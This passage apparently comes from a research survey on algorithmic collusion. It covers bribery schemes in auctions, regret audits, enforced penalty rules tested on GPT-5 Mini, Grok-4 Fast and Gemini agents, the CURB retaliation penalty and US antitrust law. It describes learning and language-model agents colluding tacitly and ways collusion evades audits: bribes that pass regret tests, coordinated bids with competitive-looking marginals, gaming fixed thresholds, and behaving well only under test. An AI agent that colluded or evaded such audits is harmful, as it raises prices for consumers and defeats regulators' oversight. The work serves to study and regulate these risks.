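An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more whatever the other players do. Removing such actions can make further actions strictly dominated, so a standard procedure in game theory repeats the removal until no strictly dominated actions remain. Nisan and Zerah prove in their main theorem that in any finite game, domination-avoiding agents eventually almost never play an action that this procedure removes.

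They then apply the theorem to a market with two identical sellers, of the kind Calvano and co-authors studied. If adjacent prices are at most $\epsilon$ apart, the procedure removes every price more than $2\epsilon$ from the Nash price. With a Nash price of 1.47 and steps of 0.01, both sellers therefore end up charging between 1.45 and 1.49. In simulations of a million rounds, exponential weights and another common no-regret algorithm reached the Nash price. Q-learning agents in the same market typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks.

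These Q-learning agents escape the theorem because they both remember recent rounds and count future profit. They can learn that a price cut starts a price war, and keep their prices high even when a cut would earn more in the current round. A domination-avoiding agent can also keep separate records for different recent histories, but it cannot give up an immediate gain for a later one. The language-model agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments probably escape the theorem for the same reason, since they seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid price wars.

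### How payments reverse the guarantee

The theorem holds for any payoffs the agents learn from, including payoffs that contain side payments. One example is the second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, where the high user pays a bribe of 0.05 if the low agent bids zero and a penalty of 5 if its own agent bids anything but 1. The penalty makes all the high agent's other bids strictly dominated, so the procedure removes them. Once the high agent can only bid 1, the bribe makes zero strictly better for the low agent than any other bid, so the procedure removes the low agent's other bids too.

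Only one outcome survives, in which the high agent bids 1, the low agent bids 0 and the seller earns nothing. Domination-avoiding agents must learn to play it almost all the time. This conclusion follows from combining Nisan and Zerah's theorem with the payment policy of Kolumbus and colleagues, though neither paper draws it. It requires only that the agents choose from a finite list of bids that includes 0 and 1.

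The theorem would not have protected this seller even without payments. In an ordinary second-price auction, a bidder earns the same from any two losing bids and pays the same price with any two winning bids, so no bid is strictly worse than another in every case and the procedure removes nothing. In a first-price auction with a bribe of 0.25 for a zero bid, the procedure removes every bid above 0.25, the same limit that no-regret agents reach.

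A rule could instead require agents to learn only from what they earn in the auction and ignore transfers. Bribes would then not affect the agents' bids. But a user who could collect bribes would have a reason to break this rule, so someone would have to check compliance.

Checking an algorithm directly is difficult. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) points out that the source code of a neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Tests before deployment cover only a small part of the situations an agent will meet, and a firm can design software to behave well during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) nevertheless argues for certifying the behaviour of agents before they make market decisions. It reports that modifying agents based on DeepSeek-R1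 to prevent collusion took considerable effort.

### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the data an algorithm produces in use. A seller passes if its swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, is close to zero for some plausible production cost. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and the regulator does not need to see the algorithm.

Ordinary regret would be too weak a test, as one of their examples shows. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can tell when a customer places a low value on both products. It charges those customers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller always charges 0.66. No single price would earn the first seller more, because the seller would lose the benefit of charging the two groups differently. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever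 it now charges 0.66, so it has swap regret and fails the audit.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a further reason for using swap regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into charging high prices. Both sellers profit and neither has ordinary regret, but at least one of them must have swap regret if they earn more than they would under competition.

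The regulator knows how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit estimates those sales from the randomness in the algorithm's pricing. If the algorithm posts a price 5 percent of the time, each result at that price counts 20 times. This works only if the algorithm tries each price at least occasionally. The 2025 version drops this condition and assumes that untried prices would have earned as much as the data allow. A seller that has experimented too little may therefore fail the audit even if it is competitive.

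The audit needs a lot of data. According to Hartline, the number of rounds required grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^2 \log\frac{k}{\beta}$$

for $k$ possible prices, a maximum price of $\bar p$, a probability of at least $\alpha$ for each price, a regret threshold of $\bar r$ and an error probability of $\beta$. With ten prices up to 1, each posted at least 1 percent of the time, and a threshold of 0.05, the squared term alone is 400 million. That many rounds is realistic in online advertising but in few other markets.

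An auction platform is in a better position because it has every bid and can calculate exactly what any other bid would have won and cost. What it doesn't know is the bidder's value. For each alternative bid $z$, let $\Delta x(z)$ be how much more often the bidder won with its actual bids than it would have with $z$, and let $\Delta p(z)$ be how much more it paid on average. A value $v$ and an amount of regret $r$ are consistent with the data if, for every $z$,

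$$v\,\Delta x(z) - \Delta p(z) \ \ge\ -r$$

Hartline suggests picking the value that requires the least regret. This version measures ordinary regret, and the audits extend the method to swap regret.

### What an audit would find after a bribe

The table shows the results of a regret test on the two bribery schemes when the users' values are 1 and 0.5. The test leaves side payments out of the agents' payoffs. In the first-price auction, the user with the higher value pays 0.25 for each zero bid, and the agents bid as Kolumbus and colleagues predict.

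| | Average payoff from the auction | Payoff from the best fixed bid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, high agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second-price, low agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price, high agent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| First-price, low agent | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

In the second-price auction, both agents pass the test even though the seller earns nothing. The outcome is an equilibrium of the ordinary auction, so no test of whether agents respond well to each other's bids can detect the bribe.

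In the first-price auction, the low agent bids zero three quarters of the time. Any small positive bid would have earned it 0.25 per auction on average, so its regret is large, at about 0.19. Its bribes equal this regret, since it receives 0.25 three quarters of the time, or 0.1875 per auction. If the auditor counted the bribes as part of the agent's payoff, the regret would disappear, so an audit that relied on the agent's own record of its payoffs would find nothing wrong.

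The test also flags only the agent that receives the bribe, not the one that pays it.

The result depends on knowing the low bidder's value. If the agents' bids are independent, the low agent's regret for an assumed value $v$ of up to 0.5 is about $0.027 + 0.321v$. An auditor who considered any value possible would assume a value of zero and find a regret of only 0.027. If the auditor had evidence that the value was at least 0.4, the smallest possible regret would be 0.155. The platform could look for such evidence in the advertiser's sales or in what the advertiser pays elsewhere.

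### What an audit can miss

The same weakness affects audits of sellers. Hartline and colleagues audited simulated Q-learning agents that had settled on high prices. They correctly found high regret when they considered only costs near the true one, but when they allowed much higher costs, the agents looked like competitive firms whose products were expensive to make. They conclude that a regulator would sometimes have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. A seller that isn't colluding can also fail the audit if its algorithm is bad at maximizing profit. They consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available.

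*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) identifies a harder problem, in which bidders coordinate their bids while each one's own distribution of bids looks exactly as it would under competition. A test that examines one bidder's price levels then flags colluders no more often than honest bidders. A regret test also fails, because honest bidders' unexplained variation already produces some regret and the colluders' regret is no higher. Any threshold lenient enough to pass the honest bidders therefore passes the colluders too.

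Looking for bids that move together is an unreliable way to detect side arrangements, because rivals' prices can move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district all face higher demand during the week. The audit of Hartline and colleagues deliberately permits correlation for this reason. Comparing bids also wouldn't help in the second-price bribery example, where both agents make the same bid every time.

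### Public rules with sanctions

The remedies so far involve judging how well an agent optimizes. A regulator could instead define suspicious conduct in advance and set penalties for it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in a market where two firms chose how much of two products to make. Firms in such markets can collude without communicating by each specializing in a different product.

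The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their written instructions prohibited collusion, but there was no enforcement. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of market division and applied a public schedule of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35 to 100 percent of its profit in the round, and finally a temporary suspension. Every firm received its current status each round, and a firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines.

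The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others. They ran each of the six combinations 15 times, for a total of 90 runs per condition. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialization exceeded their Nash levels.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
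| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations. The written prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues found that instructions against collusion affected agents in their pricing game, so the effect of a prohibition seems to depend on the model and the setting.

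The main doubt about the result is that the collusion score measures concentration and specialization, the same two things the program checked for. Agents that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would get a better score even if customers gained little. Profits fell by 16 percent, but fines may account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They did not test firms that could message or pay each other.

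The program also enforced the rules often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and penalizing at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round, and agents kept triggering penalties, so the rules did not simply deter collusion from the start.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence. If collusion raises profit by $\Delta\pi$ per round, $p$ is the probability of a penalty and $S$ is its expected cost, then collusion does not pay when

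$$pS \ \ge\ \Delta\pi$$

In the second-price example, bribery earns the high user almost 0.5 more per auction than truthful bidding. If the platform caught the scheme in one auction in ten, it would need a penalty of about 5, or five times the value of the item, to deter the high user. In the first-price example, the high user gains only 0.0625, so a penalty of 0.625 would be enough at the same detection rate.

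The platform would still need a reliable sign of collusion. Low bids alone are not enough, because honest agents that always lose can also bid low.

### Discouraging retaliation during learning

The foresighted agents that escape Nisan and Zerah's theorem can keep prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose making retaliation costly while the agent learns. Their method, CURB, compares how the agent acts after its rival has cooperated with how it acts after its rival has deviated. It then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

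$$r_j^{\text{shaped}} = r_j - \lambda\,\big\|\pi_j(\cdot \mid \text{rival deviated}) - \pi_j(\cdot \mid \text{rival cooperated})\big\|_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent acts the same way in both cases and 1 if the actions it takes in one case never occur in the other. For example, if an agent chooses between a high and a low price, and charges the high one 90 percent of the time after cooperation but 10 percent of the time after a deviation, the distance is 0.8.

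This measure detects any punishment severe enough to deter a rival. If the punishment would lower the rival's payoff by an average of 0.1 per round, and payoffs span a range of 1, the distance must be at least about 0.1. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two players and a large enough $\lambda$, Q-learning cannot settle on collusion that depends on threats, assuming the program can distinguish deviation from cooperation fairly reliably. In their experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning agents in both price and quantity competition.

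CURB addresses only one cause of low revenue, which is agents reacting to each other's deviations. Its penalty is zero in the second-price bribery scheme, where neither agent reacts to the other, and would also be zero for Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders, whose low bids did not depend on retaliation. CURB might also discourage useful competition, since an agent that cuts its price in response to a rival's price cut is also reacting to a deviation.

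Users who profit from collusion have no reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily, so it would be most practical where a platform supplies the bidding software or can require approved agents.

### Agreement when software makes the deal

US competition law concentrates on agreements. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a plaintiff in a price-fixing case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, must prove an agreement among competitors, or a "meeting of the minds". Tacit collusion alone is "not in itself unlawful", as the Supreme Court put it in 1993. Courts may infer an agreement from parallel conduct only if there is further evidence that the firms did not act independently. One reason for this caution, which Judge Stephen Breyer gave in 1988, is that a court could hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react.

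The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. *Operational Agency* says the difficulty is proving an agreement among landlords who have each handed their pricing to the same central system. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that courts can't rely on a model's written chain of thought as evidence of collusion.

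Legislators have started to change the rules. California passed a law in 2025 that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. San Francisco had already banned algorithmic rent-setting in 2024. That ban is a per se rule, meaning it prohibits the practice whatever its effects in each case. Under the alternative, the rule of reason, a court weighs a practice's purpose and effects. Hartline and colleagues would apply their audit as a per se rule and use the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible.

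In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticize measures that try to stop all exchange of information between algorithms. They count California's law, a 2025 New York law and a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025 among these measures. They object that learning itself creates useful information, as in this example with three actions.

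| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half of the rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than zero overall. But an agent with no swap regret learns to play action 1 in the first half, switches to action 2 in the second, and earns at least 0.25 per round on average. The agent's own choices come to reflect the state of its environment, although nobody sent it a message. The paper proves that this can also happen when the environment is another learning agent. A ban on all useful information between algorithms would therefore also ban learning that leads to competitive prices. The proof uses a specially constructed game, so it doesn't show how often this conflict would arise in real markets.

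This objection is much weaker against limits on payments, because an agent can learn to bid well without receiving money from a rival. A bribe also looks more like an agreement than tacit collusion does, since one user offers money for a particular bid and the other user's agent collects it. But the second user may never have seen the offer, and their agent may only have learned that bidding zero earns more. Kolumbus and colleagues note that dealings between algorithmic agents still lack clear legal boundaries and effective enforcement.

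### What records of transfers would add

A platform could require bidders to log every payment between their agents and keep these logs with the bids. In the second-price example, where both agents pass the regret test, the logs may be the only evidence of the scheme. In the first-price example, they would explain the low agent's regret of 0.1875, which might otherwise look like the result of a badly designed algorithm.

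The timing of payments would matter more than their size, because ordinary purchases between agents would not repeatedly coincide with a rival's zero bids. Users could hide the pattern by paying once a week, but the receiving agent would then need another way to connect the money with its bids.

A log of completed payments would show the bribes in the second-price scheme but would still usually omit the penalty, because the high agent almost never pays it. The bribes depend on the commitment to pay that penalty, so the rule would have to cover payment policies as well as payments. A user who had disclosed such a policy could no longer easily claim that the agent had acted alone.

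Disclosure can also harm honest users, because a payment policy may reveal their business relationships or trading strategies. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes the same trade-off for pricing algorithms, where an authority might see anything from part of the price history to the full code and training data. It investigates whether the structure of learned strategies alone could show collusion, without information about demand or training. The platform could keep payment policies confidential and inspect them only when the bids and transfers looked suspicious.

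Logs would work best where agents must use a payment system that the platform can monitor, because rivals could otherwise pay each other through an outside account or a third company. Even complete logs would not reveal arrangements that involve no transfers, such as a shared operator or a lottery scheme enforced by contract.
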